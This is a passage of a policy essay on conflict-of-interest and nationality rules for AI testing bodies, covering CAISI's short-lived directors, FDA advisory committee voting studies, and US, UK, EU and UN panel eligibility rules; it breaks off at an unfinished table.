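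Accounts differ on whether Burns had started work. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported on the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the department picked someone else while Burns was still in the "onboarding process". An earlier version of her article had said that he would leave CAISI. The Washington Post's anonymous sources, relayed in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), said that Burns started on Monday, and that on Thursday the White House pushed him out and officials asked him to resign.

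The two versions may describe the same four days, since new federal employees spend much of their first week on paperwork. Most later reports followed the Post's version, including AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which describes a director "hired and then fired within days". But Mitchell (2026) repeated the onboarding version in *SCOOP* in July.

The reason is also in dispute. The Commerce Department thanked Burns and explained only that it had decided to go in a different direction. According to the Post's sources, officials were worried about his past work at Anthropic, and some senior White House staff had not heard about his selection in advance. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, summarised the Post as reporting that the White House removed him after realising where he had worked. The Commerce Department presumably knew this already.

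Anthropic was then in a bitter quarrel with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, it would not loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared the company a "supply chain risk". Even so, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model.

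Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, and that the government had "bumped" him because of his association with the company. Ball had already called the government's treatment of Anthropic "attempted corporate murder" in Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026), published in February. His claim about the stock is easier to accept than his explanation of the government's motives, though he did not say whether Burns had sold or forfeited his shares.

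Concern about conflicts of interest and a grudge against Anthropic would both have counted against Burns, so the two motives are hard to tell apart. He had also worked at OpenAI, but the reported objections concerned only Anthropic, which suggests the grudge played a part. However, Anthropic was his more recent employer, so a neutral official would also have worried about it more than about OpenAI.

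### What a neutral rule would have required

The federal rules already covered most of Burns's situation and would not have required his removal. He would have had to sell any remaining Anthropic shares or stay out of matters that affected them. He would also have had to step aside from matters to which Anthropic was a party for a year after he resigned, probably until early 2027. The same would have applied to OpenAI only if he had left it within the past year.

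It is less clear what work Burns could have done on Anthropic's competitors. In one of the regulation's examples, an official who has offered to buy a restaurant from a property developer should not evaluate the developer's bid to rent offices to the government, or a competing bid. Those bids compete for a single lease, whereas CAISI normally tests each company's model separately. An ethics official could therefore reasonably have let Burns oversee a test of OpenAI's model but kept him away from a ranking of OpenAI's models against Anthropic's.

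An exception for Anthropic itself would have been hard to justify, because a director has wide discretion, the matters are sensitive, and the head of NIST could have taken them over.

In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and CAISI's director was involved in the talks about restoring access. Burns would have had to leave those talks to someone else. The best neutral argument against appointing him is that only a few companies build frontier models, and the centre's head would have been unable to deal with one of them during a crisis.

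A government that found this unacceptable could adopt a stricter rule, such as barring anyone from directing CAISI within a year of leaving a frontier developer. That rule would have excluded Burns, and would also exclude a recent employee of OpenAI, Google or xAI. Burns would have known about the rule before he moved. The Commerce Department already has a document for telling job candidates about such rules, its *Summary of Ethics Rules for Persons Considering Employment* (2022).

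The impartiality regulation includes a note that nothing in it suggests employees should stay out of a matter because of their political, religious or moral views. If officials objected to Burns because they associated him with Anthropic's politics, they could not have relied on this rule. But the rule governs which matters an employee works on and does not give anyone a right to a post, so the White House could still prefer another candidate.

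### Chris Fall

The other candidate, Chris Fall, had spent most of his career in government and universities. According to Financial Express's *Who is Chris Fall?*, he has a doctorate in neuroscience, worked for more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research and ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had no recent job at an AI company that would have required him to step aside.

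He could therefore deal with Anthropic in June. Financial Express, citing Politico, reported that he was behind that month's discussions with the company's executives. The government lifted the controls after two to three weeks. Anthropic announced that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders would need CAISI's own report to check that claim, even if CAISI's director has no industry ties.

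Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April announcement had called him the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former engineering dean, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

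CAISI has tried a director from the industry and one from government, and neither stayed long. Fall, the government scientist, had no conflict of interest, but his stay was still short. Nobody has explained why, so it is little evidence of whether government scientists make good directors.

### Academics on loan

Universities and think tanks can lend staff to the US government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which CAISI can use to borrow academics. Someone on loan will return to the same employer, so whether they have a conflict of interest can depend on who funds that employer.

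The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) raised this question about the Biden White House. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and used the Act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it each month.

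Almost all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife were the foundation's main funders. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan then helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

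Republican Senator Ted Cruz complained in letters to federal agencies in 2024 that fellows hired this way might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts. The newspaper asked RAND, the research organisation Matheny now leads, for comment from him but printed none.

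The evidence of influence is weak. Buchanan's policy matched what Anthropic wanted, but the company's letter came in 2025, long after Matheny had hired him. Many people who never received money from Open Philanthropy also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. The Examiner itself acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

Cruz still had a point about the rules, because Section 208 counts the financial interests of an employee's university but not those of its donors. The impartiality regulation could cover such a link only through its general clause, which lets employees raise any other circumstance that might cast doubt on their impartiality. If Buchanan had been testing Anthropic's models at CAISI, outsiders would have wanted to know about Moskovitz's stake, but it is not clear that Buchanan would have had to disclose it on any form.

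CAISI could fix this with little effort by publishing the home institution of every person on loan and that institution's main funders. In 2025, Dustin Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

### The recruitment argument

The case for strict rules is that a tester who hopes to work for a company can favor that company without falsifying anything, for instance by trying to break a model's safeguards for only six hours instead of ten.

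Hoping for a job at an AI company could also make a panel member tougher. If the company wants to hire people who find flaws that its own staff missed, a harsh and accurate test would improve her chances. A company's safety team probably wants such people, but an executive trying to meet a release deadline is less likely to.

The case against strict rules is mostly about money. A federal official counts as "senior" with a base salary of at least $197,220, while some of the British institute's staff turned down industry packages worth millions. CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay about 50 people at that salary, with nothing left for computers. A researcher who also has to give up shares in a fast-growing company may lose far more than the difference in pay.

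A long ban on working for AI companies afterwards would make the post even less attractive, particularly to young researchers, who would be giving up the main employers in their field. It would also keep out the people who know most about how the companies train and test their models. It would matter little to officials near retirement.

Some of these tools would limit the government's access to expertise more than others. Requiring staff to sell shares wouldn't limit it. Recusing a recruit from one company's products for a year would limit it only slightly if colleagues can cover, which a larger budget would make easier. A one-year ban on private advice about CAISI's tests would leave former staff free to do almost any other work at an AI company. If the government wanted a complete break, it could pay departing staff to wait a few months, as some private firms do when senior staff leave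 for a competitor.

Predictable rules would also help with recruitment. According to Ball, Burns gave up his stock and moved house before he lost the job. Other researchers at AI companies now have to consider that the same could happen to them, even if they follow every written rule.

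## What drug advisory committees show about conflict rules

The dispute over strict conflict rules is about how much a tie to a company changes someone's judgement and how much expertise a government loses by excluding people with ties. AI panels are too new to settle either question, and no AI testing body has a long public record of its members' votes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the country, does have such a record. More than 30 committees of outside experts advise it, according to GAO (2026). Members often vote on whether a particular drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and an official reads out their financial ties at the start of the meeting. Researchers have matched these ties to the votes at meetings going back to the late 1990s.

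The FDA doesn't have to follow a committee's advice but usually does. Its decision matched the recommendation in 262 of 298 cases between 2010 and 2021, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025).

A committee has about ten standing members, mostly doctors and academics, and the FDA adds temporary members for particular meetings. Voting members are special government employees, so section 208 applies to them. They report their ties on a form before each meeting. The FDA can then exclude a member, let her speak without voting, or grant a waiver. A drug industry representative also attends but has no vote.

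### The first voting studies

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) reviewed the transcripts of 221 FDA drug advisory committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a tie to an affected company, but members very rarely recused themselves. Peter Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over poor disclosure.

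Only 76 of the meetings included a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. The researchers counted ties to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) and to its competitors. Members with either kind of tie were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues at the same meeting who had none.

Separating ties to competitors from ties to the sponsor gave an odd result. Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, although approval would presumably hurt the competitor. Members with ties to the sponsor were 26% less likely to vote for it, but only 11 meetings had both such members and a split vote, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

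The FDA argued that the study therefore found no sign of members voting for their own financial interests. Lurie and colleagues suggested that members with ties to any drug company might be friendlier to the whole industry. Members might also see that a lenient decision on one company's drug makes it easier for the next company to get approval.

Excluding the members who had ties would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 of the 76 meetings and more favourable at eight, but it would not have changed the recommendation at any of them.

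The study did not cover a well-known 2005 meeting at which a committee considered whether three painkillers, known as COX-2 inhibitors, should stay on the market. Members who had received consulting fees from the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without ties. If the FDA had excluded the consultants, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs.

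The FDA then paid a research firm to repeat the work with more data. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) used Public Citizen's records and added meetings up to early 2008, including some on vaccines and medical devices. The 172 usable meetings showed the same pattern that Lurie and colleagues had found, but most of the differences were no longer statistically significant.

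At 139 of these meetings, at least one member had a tie. Excluding those members would have changed seven outcomes, but six of the changes would have created or broken an evenly split vote. Only one recommendation would have turned from yes to no. In May 2007 a committee voted 9–6 that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, exceeded its risks for children aged one to four with no history of wheezing.

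### One company or several

Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors complicated both studies. Ackerley and colleagues counted them in both groups, although it was unclear which vote would serve their interests. If such members behave differently from those with ties only to the sponsor, counting them together could hide a real effect.

In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011, grouping members by their financial ties. Members whose only tie was to the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favor than members without ties, with an odds ratio of 1.49. If 60% of members without ties vote that way, this means about 69% of members with a tie only to the sponsor do. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with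 no ties.

The kind of tie also mattered. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had an odds ratio of 4.97 for voting in its favour, which would raise the 60% to about 88%. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) adds that owning part of the sponsor, or giving paid talks for it alone, was also linked to more votes in its favour. Members who received speaking or similar fees from both sides were less likely to support the sponsor than members without ties.

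Pham-Kanter gave Relias Media several possible explanations. People with several ties may depend less on any one company, or they may be more expert or more sceptical to begin with. She also warned that members might collect extra ties to look unbiased. A rule that punished ties to one company but excused ties to several would encourage this.

Her finding fits the earlier result that excluding members rarely changes the outcome. The median share of members with a conflict was about 13%, so a typical committee of 12 had one or two. If each was ten percentage points more likely to vote yes, together they would add less than a fifth of a vote. The bias would matter in a close vote or on a committee with many conflicted members, as in the painkiller case.

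### Newer evidence

Later studies have mostly found no link between ties and votes. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) examined the committee that reviews drugs for digestive diseases and found no significant association in 476 votes at 34 meetings from 1998 to 2018. But only 33 votes came from members with ties to the sponsor, and the range of plausible results was wide enough to include Pham-Kanter's estimate. The paper also cites two other studies, one of the cancer committee and one of all the committees, that found no association.

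Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that committee members with ties were slightly more likely to vote for approval when ties were defined by the FDA's narrow measure, but less likely when a broader measure was used. Members' level of expertise predicted their votes better than their ties did.

The table compares the four studies that measured ties to sponsors and competitors separately. A ratio above 1 means members with ties were more likely to vote for the product than members without them. The first two rows are ratios of probabilities and the last two are ratios of odds, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

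| Study | Period | Meetings with usable votes | Ties to the sponsor | Ties to competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | 2001–2004 | 76 | 0.74 (not significant) | 1.20 |
| Ackerley and colleagues | 2001–2008 | 172 | 0.85 (not significant) | 1.13 (not significant) |
| Pham-Kanter | 1997–2011 | 379 | 1.49 for the sponsor alone; 1.16 for the sponsor and competitors (not significant) | No detectable bias |
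| Khan and colleagues | 1998–2018 | 34 | 1.18 (not significant) | 0.94 (not significant) |

Joseph Golec and James Cooper also compared whole committees' recommendations with the FDA's final decisions. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported that committees whose ties on balance favoured the drug recommended approval 80% of the time, compared with 69% for committees without conflicts. The FDA approved 90% of the drugs reviewed by the first group and 71% of those reviewed by the second. Golec and Cooper saw little evidence of bias, since the drugs that conflicted committees recommended may have been better. But the FDA usually follows its committees, so its decisions are a poor independent check on them.

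### What the voting studies miss

The studies covered only members whom the FDA had allowed to vote. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, compared this to judging a sieve by what slips through (CSPI 2024). In the early 2000s the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. The studies therefore found that modest ties had a small effect after officials had removed the largest ones, which doesn't tell us what would happen if officials stopped screening.

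Some ties also went unrecorded. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter (the same researcher as Pham-Kanter) and Mankowitz (2026) studied the members whom the FDA appoints to represent patients and the public. At 38% of 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022, at least one of these members was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies. At 11%, the group had received money from the sponsor itself.

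The members often did not disclose these affiliations at the meeting. The FDA treats such an affiliation as a question of appearance and can let the member take part. It publishes waivers for formal conflicts but has never published these permissions, which it grants at 27% of meetings.

Studies of votes don't measure what members say in discussion, which the FDA says is a member's main impact. If a member with a conflict of interest persuades three colleagues, researchers count those colleagues' votes as independent. Lurie and colleagues tested for this influence by checking whether committees with more conflicted members gave drugs more support, and found no relationship.

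### The cap on waivers

Congress tightened the rules in 2007. From October that year, the FDA could waive a conflict only if the committee needed the member's essential expertise. Congress also required the FDA to cut its waiver rate in steps, to three-quarters of the 2007 level by 2012. In 2008 the FDA went further than the law required and stopped granting waivers to members whose conflicting interests, together with those of their spouses and minor children, exceeded $50,000.

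In an earlier version of their paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, Cooper and Golec reported that the average expertise of drug advisory committee members dropped sharply after an act of Congress in effect excluded members with conflicts, and they attributed the drop to the act. They also found that expertise strongly affects votes, which suggests that the committees' advice changed, though not necessarily for the worse.

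A committee can also lose expertise it particularly needs. In 2005, before the cap, a committee considered the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, without a cardiologist. Its only cardiologist was absent, partly because he had a conflict of interest.

The evidence on vacant seats and delays is much weaker. The voting studies cover only meetings that took place, so they exclude any that the FDA postponed for lack of members. The FDA can also hide a vacancy by bringing in a temporary member for the day. Ackerley and colleagues found that 97% of meetings on particular products had at least one temporary member, and that on average five of the 12 committee members were temporary. But some of them came for their special knowledge, and seats can stay empty because officials are slow to fill them. The cap may plausibly have left seats empty and delayed reviews, but these figures do not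 prove it.

Lurie and colleagues doubted that experts without ties were so scarce. The share of members with conflicts ranged from 10% on the reproductive health committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee, and seven of the 16 committees kept it at or below 20%. The researchers thought the other committees could do the same with more effort. But companies may pay fewer consultants in some fields than in others, in which case effort would not be enough.

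Congress removed the cap in 2012, in the FDA Safety and Innovation Act, but conflicts didn't return to their old level, at least on the digestive diseases committee. Members with ties cast about 33% of its votes in 2001–2005, 8% in 2006–2010, 7% in 2011–2015 and 10% in 2016–2020. The FDA's own policies may have mattered more than the cap, or staff may have got used to looking for members without ties.

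In a survey of more than 400 current and former FDA advisory committee members, reported in Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*, 67% said that experts with conflicts should be able to take part without voting, 23% would let them vote, and 10% would keep them out. Nonvoting members can still influence the discussion, though researchers can measure only the influence of votes.

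### How far this applies to AI

Most ties in the drug studies were small. Of the consulting ties that Ackerley and colleagues recorded, 83% were worth $10,000 or less, and only two investments were above $100,000. A former employee of an AI company may own shares worth several times that amount. The drug studies can't show how a holding that large affects judgement, but Pham-Kanter found that ownership was one of the ties most strongly linked to votes for the sponsor. This strengthens the case for requiring AI testers to sell their shares.

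A vote on a drug may also matter less to shareholders than a test of a frontier model. *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* (Golec and Vernon, 2009), which the FDA helped fund, found that most committee meetings in 2006 had weak or insignificant effects on the share prices of the companies concerned. However, the sample of product meetings was small, and investors may have anticipated the results. A large drug company has many products, whereas an AI developer may depend on one new model, so a bad test result could cost the developer's shareholders more.

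Recusal works less well on an AI panel than on a drug advisory committee. A doctor with a tie to one drug company can take part in many meetings that don't concern that company or its competitors, but an AI panel discusses the same few companies again and again. This strengthens the case for choosing AI panel members without ties.

But because there are so few AI developers, evaluators are also likely to have worked with several of them, and drug committee members with ties to several companies showed no detectable bias. This weakens the case for excluding, say, a researcher with small grants from three competing AI companies. She might treat all three fairly and still be too friendly to the industry as a whole, which would matter if the panel were advising on how strict the rules for all developers should be. Votes on individual drugs do not test for that kind of bias.

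Access is a bigger difference. A drug company must give the FDA its trial data if it wants to sell the drug, and committee members do not need to stay on good terms with the company to see it. AI testing in the United States and Britain is voluntary, so a harsh testing body could lose access to the next model even if none of its staff has a financial tie. Strict rules on money would not solve this, so they would help less than in a system where the law guaranteed access. Panels can still ask members to declare their own access to companies' models, though the FDA's experience with patient groups suggests a vague question at the end of a form will not be enough.

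Testers produce measurements as well as votes. Eleven independent members can outvote one biased colleague, which is largely why excluding members with ties rarely changed a result. A model test may depend on three or four people, and one with a tie to the developer could leave out an attack without the others knowing. This strengthens the case for strict conflict rules for the people who design and run tests.

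However, a measurement is easier to check than a judgement. If the testers keep full records, a second team can repeat the test on the same model and compare the results. When a tester has rare skills and a small conflict of interest, having a second team repeat her tests may be a better safeguard than excluding her, but only if that team has the same access and enough time before the model is released.

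The vote was unanimous at 34 of the 76 meetings in the first study, perhaps often because the trial data were clear enough to leave little room for bias. Conflicts of interest have more room to affect conclusions in AI testing, where methods are less settled.

The main argument against strict conflict rules is the shortage of experts. The drug committees seem to have lost expertise when Congress tightened their rules, even though American medicine has many specialists in most fields. An AI panel would have far fewer qualified people to choose from, so a rule covering every kind of tie would probably make it lose more expertise than the FDA did. This is a reason to ban the ties most clearly linked to biased votes, such as shares and paid advisory posts with a single company, and to be more flexible about research grants.

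## Citizenship and nationality rules

Testing bodies can exclude experts because of their nationality as well as their financial ties, so an expert who has never owned shares in an AI company or taken a grant from one may still be ineligible.

The United States uses nationality rules mainly to exclude people, because it fears that a tester might pass a model, or knowledge of its weaknesses, to a rival state. The European Union and the United Nations use them mainly to spread seats among countries, so that no country dominates a panel. Security rules work badly if they shut out harmless people or let in dangerous ones, while quotas work badly if they replace strong candidates with weak ones, or if governments ignore a panel's findings even though their own nationals sit on it.

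### Federal jobs and guest researchers

A 1976 executive order reserves posts in the competitive service, the largest part of the federal civil service, for American citizens and nationals. An agency can hire a foreigner for these posts only when it cannot find a qualified citizen. Other federal posts are more open to foreigners, but annual spending laws generally allow agencies to pay only citizens and a few other groups, such as permanent residents seeking citizenship.

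These rules cover CAISI's employees and apply regardless of how much of a threat a person's country poses. A Canadian on a work visa would normally have as little chance of a permanent post as a Russian, although Canada and the United States share intelligence closely.

Foreign scientists can also work in the laboratories of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, as associates rather than federal employees. In February 2026, Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* reported that the agency was limiting foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to three years and requiring senior officials to review the agreements that give them access to its laboratories. One source at NIST said that because a science doctorate takes five to seven years, the limit would in effect ban all foreign doctoral students, including those from friendly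 countries.

NIST's press office told journalists that the policy was meant to safeguard American science, according to Boulder Reporting Lab. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) objected in a letter to the agency that American industry relies heavily on foreign talent in emerging fields. They asked for an answer by 25 February and received none. On 6 March the acting director, Craig Burkhardt, told NIST's researchers by email that there was no explicit ban on foreign associates from any country and no mandatory time limit. Boulder Reporting Lab described the email as the first written communication to the researchers about the policies.

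NIST may therefore never have had a formal limit, but people had already reacted as if it did. In Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens*, an outside researcher said that some group leaders were losing eight or more team members. An unwritten rule is particularly hard on people because they cannot check whether it applies to them or appeal it. Any limit on NIST associates would presumably cover foreign researchers who worked with CAISI, most of whom could easily find work elsewhere.

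### Clearances and the June 2026 order

People who handle classified information need a security clearance, and a 1995 executive order generally restricts clearances to American citizens. An agency with a compelling reason can give a foreigner with special expertise limited access for a particular project, but only if investigators can examine the past ten years of the person's life. The agency cannot share anything that the government would not release to the person's own country. A British cryptographer might qualify, but a Chinese one almost certainly would not, because the United States releases very little classified information to China.

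Citizenship doesn't guarantee a clearance. Investigators also consider relatives, property and contacts abroad, so a naturalised citizen whose parents live in Shanghai may wait longer than her colleagues or be turned down.

Clearances became more important to AI testing on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber-attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

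The order contains no citizenship rule, but classifying the process excludes most non-citizens in practice, because anyone who sees the benchmark needs a clearance and clearance holders are almost always citizens. Developers' access agreements must also meet "insider-risk" requirements where appropriate, which could be used to further limit who handles a model.

The government has plausible reasons for secrecy. A realistic cyber test might use unpatched software flaws or techniques that American intelligence agencies use. Developers who knew the threshold could also train a model to score just below it. These reasons justify hiding the test questions and the threshold, but they are less convincing for the general method, such as how many attempts the testers make or how they combine the scores.

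Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the start date. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether every tester needs a clearance or only those who see the benchmark. If every tester needs one, the framework excludes non-citizens from work they could do safely, such as writing the software that runs the tests.

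A citizens-only process leaves the agencies involved with fewer people to recruit from when they could use more help. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center argued that the Treasury, one of the three agencies in charge, lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks. It also noted that the administration had cut the staff of another, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, by a third.

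In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticised the framework because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. She proposed having research centres that work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models as third parties. Their staff already work in secure facilities. This would add a second opinion, but the assessors would still need clearances, so it would do little for foreign researchers.

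### Export controls

A government can also exclude foreign testers by restricting access to the model. June's export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required Anthropic to suspend access for any foreign national, according to the Brennan Center. Officials worried that foreign adversaries could bypass the models' limits on finding software vulnerabilities.

The controls did not mention testing bodies and lasted only a few weeks. But read literally, they would have cut off a French engineer at an American private evaluator and most of the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, although permanent residents are normally exempt. A testing body that depends on foreign staff could suddenly lose much of its capacity without any change to its membership rules.

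### Bills that name countries

The *TEST AI Act of 2025*, a bill proposed by five U.S. senators, would have a working group of at most ten people advise on standards for evaluating the AI systems that federal agencies use. Three members would be government officials or their deputies, and they would choose the rest from companies and universities. The bill includes the rule "No citizen of a covered foreign country may serve as a member". The covered countries are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

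The clause bars people based on citizenship, which doesn't always match the risk. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese scientist who becomes an American citizen normally loses her Chinese citizenship and could serve. Iran makes it hard to give up its citizenship, so an Iranian engineer who became an American decades ago might still be Iranian under Iranian law and therefore barred. A Canadian who consults for a Chinese state company could join.

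The secrets at stake also seem modest. Members might see sensitive material, but the clause would mostly protect the working group's main product, a strategy for measurement standards that the Commerce Department would have to publish. The bill would also let the director of NIST hire "any expert" he considers necessary to build the testing facilities, with no similar ban, though the general federal rules would still apply to those hires.

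A June 2026 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) proposes a different kind of restriction. It would set up a new testing centre within NIST, which could share information and exchange staff with similar centres abroad, but not with those in a "foreign adversary". The draft defines that term by reference to a defence law that lists the same four countries as the Senate bill. It contains no nationality rule for the centre's own staff. The restriction would therefore exclude a Briton on exchange from a Chinese institute but not a Chinese citizen on exchange from a British one.

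Congress has not passed either proposal. In June 2026, PolicySoup's tracker page for the bill, *TEST AI Act of 2025*, showed the Senate version still in committee. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills the House Science Committee approved in July had reached the floor.

### Vetting by residence in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute puts more weight on where applicants have lived. Its technical posts are open to almost all nationalities, but its other posts follow civil service rules, which admit only British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some Europeans.

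Security vetting depends on residence in Britain because officials want a record they can check, and for the most sensitive posts they expect around ten years of residence. A German who arrived last month and a Briton who has spent the past ten years in Singapore both lack that record. The government can still reserve some sensitive posts for British nationals.

Where a person lives is a better guide than her citizenship to what officials can find out about her, but a clean record in London doesn't show whether a foreign government could put pressure on her parents. The British approach also relies on vetting officers' judgement, which outsiders can't inspect.

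OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, give the institute access to their models before release, knowing that some of its testers could not get a job at CAISI. This suggests that developers do not insist on testers from their own country, though they may share less with the institute than they would with American officials.

### Sixty seats and thirty countries

The regulation that set up the Scientific Panel requires the European Commission to appoint one to three nationals of each of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the 27 EU members plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Nationals of these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel. The quota is not intended to guard against espionage.

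At least 48 of the 60 seats (four-fifths) must go to nationals of European Economic Area (EEA) countries, which leaves at most 12 for everyone else, including Britons, Americans and Indians. The Swiss also fall in this second group, because Switzerland belongs to the European Free Trade Association but not to the EEA. If each of the 30 EEA countries has one seat, half of the panel is already full. The table shows how many countries could then have the maximum of three.

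| Members from outside the 30 countries | Seats for the 30 countries | Seats left after one each | Countries that could have three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 | 18 | 9 |
| 6 | 54 | 24 | 12 |
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 15 |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) summarises the rule as at least one expert and at most three per country. Under the regulation, however, this range applies only if a country has qualified applicants and the panel can still cover the necessary fields. The Commission could have appointed a fourth German if nobody else knew enough about, say, biological risks, although the regulation's preamble seems to rule this out. The four-fifths requirement has no such exception.

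The limit of three also covers only the 30 countries. On paper, Americans could fill all 12 of the outside seats.

The Commission counts experts by citizenship, regardless of where they work. A Greek professor who has spent her career at Stanford counts towards the 48. An Indian professor who has taught in Munich for 20 years counts towards the 12 unless he has become a German citizen. The regulation does not specify how to count someone with both French and Canadian citizenship, but the natural reading is that she is a French national and can take one of France's seats.

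Under the quota, Germany, with more than 80 million people, can have at most three members, while Malta, with about half a million, is meant to have one. If the best 60 applicants had included eight Germans, five of them would have been left out. The loss of expertise is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the Commission can give the hardest tasks to the strongest members, although weak members still vote on alerts.

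The quota also limits what outsiders could do together. Twelve outside members would be too few to pass a formal alert, which needs 31 votes, or a request for information from a developer, which needs 20 supporters. They could raise an issue by asking for a public hearing, which needs only three members, but they could not force the Commission to respond to it.

The regulation deals with security after appointment. The Commission considers "security concerns" when it assigns members to tasks, and members must follow the EU's rules on classified information. For the more sensitive grades, those rules generally require a clearance from a national authority, so a member's own government can affect what she can read. An American member could vote on an alert without being able to see some of the evidence.

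When the panel needs a developer's confidential documents, only the members working on that task receive them. They must first explain how they will use and protect the material, and the AI Office can refuse if it foresees a security problem. This check concerns members' conduct and applies regardless of nationality.

### Two seats each at the United Nations

The General Assembly resolution that created the UN's scientific panel on AI allows at most two members of the same nationality and at most two with the same affiliation. Two of the panel's 40 seats is 5%, the same share as the EU's limit of three out of 60, but the UN does not guarantee each country a minimum number of seats. At least 153 of the UN's 193 member states have no seat.

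The limit of two members per nationality means that the 40-member panel must include at least 20 nationalities. The United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, can have at most four seats between them. The limit restricts expertise less than it seems to, since a Kenyan or Indian researcher at an American university doesn't count toward the American limit.

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a political council and a separate expert committee. The council would have 40 member states, with three or four seats for each region and the rest open to election. It would approve a committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government. Countries would compete for influence on the council, so the expert committee would need less geographical balance. They also warned that the council would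 lose credibility if the leading AI countries were not on it.

The UN instead combined the two in one panel of individuals. Including a country's nationals has not guaranteed its support. The United States voted against the appointments in February 2026, although two Americans were on the list. But a panel made up mostly of Americans and Europeans would have been much less likely to persuade the other member states. The International AI Safety Report, a separate review of the research, has advisers nominated by governments, also to win their support.

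### One researcher and seven testing bodies

Suppose a Chinese citizen with an American doctorate is among the world's best at testing whether AI models can hack. She is a permanent resident of the United States and has no ties to any AI company. The table shows how her chances of joining a panel change when she becomes an American citizen.

| Testing body | As a Chinese citizen | As an American citizen |
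|---|---|---|
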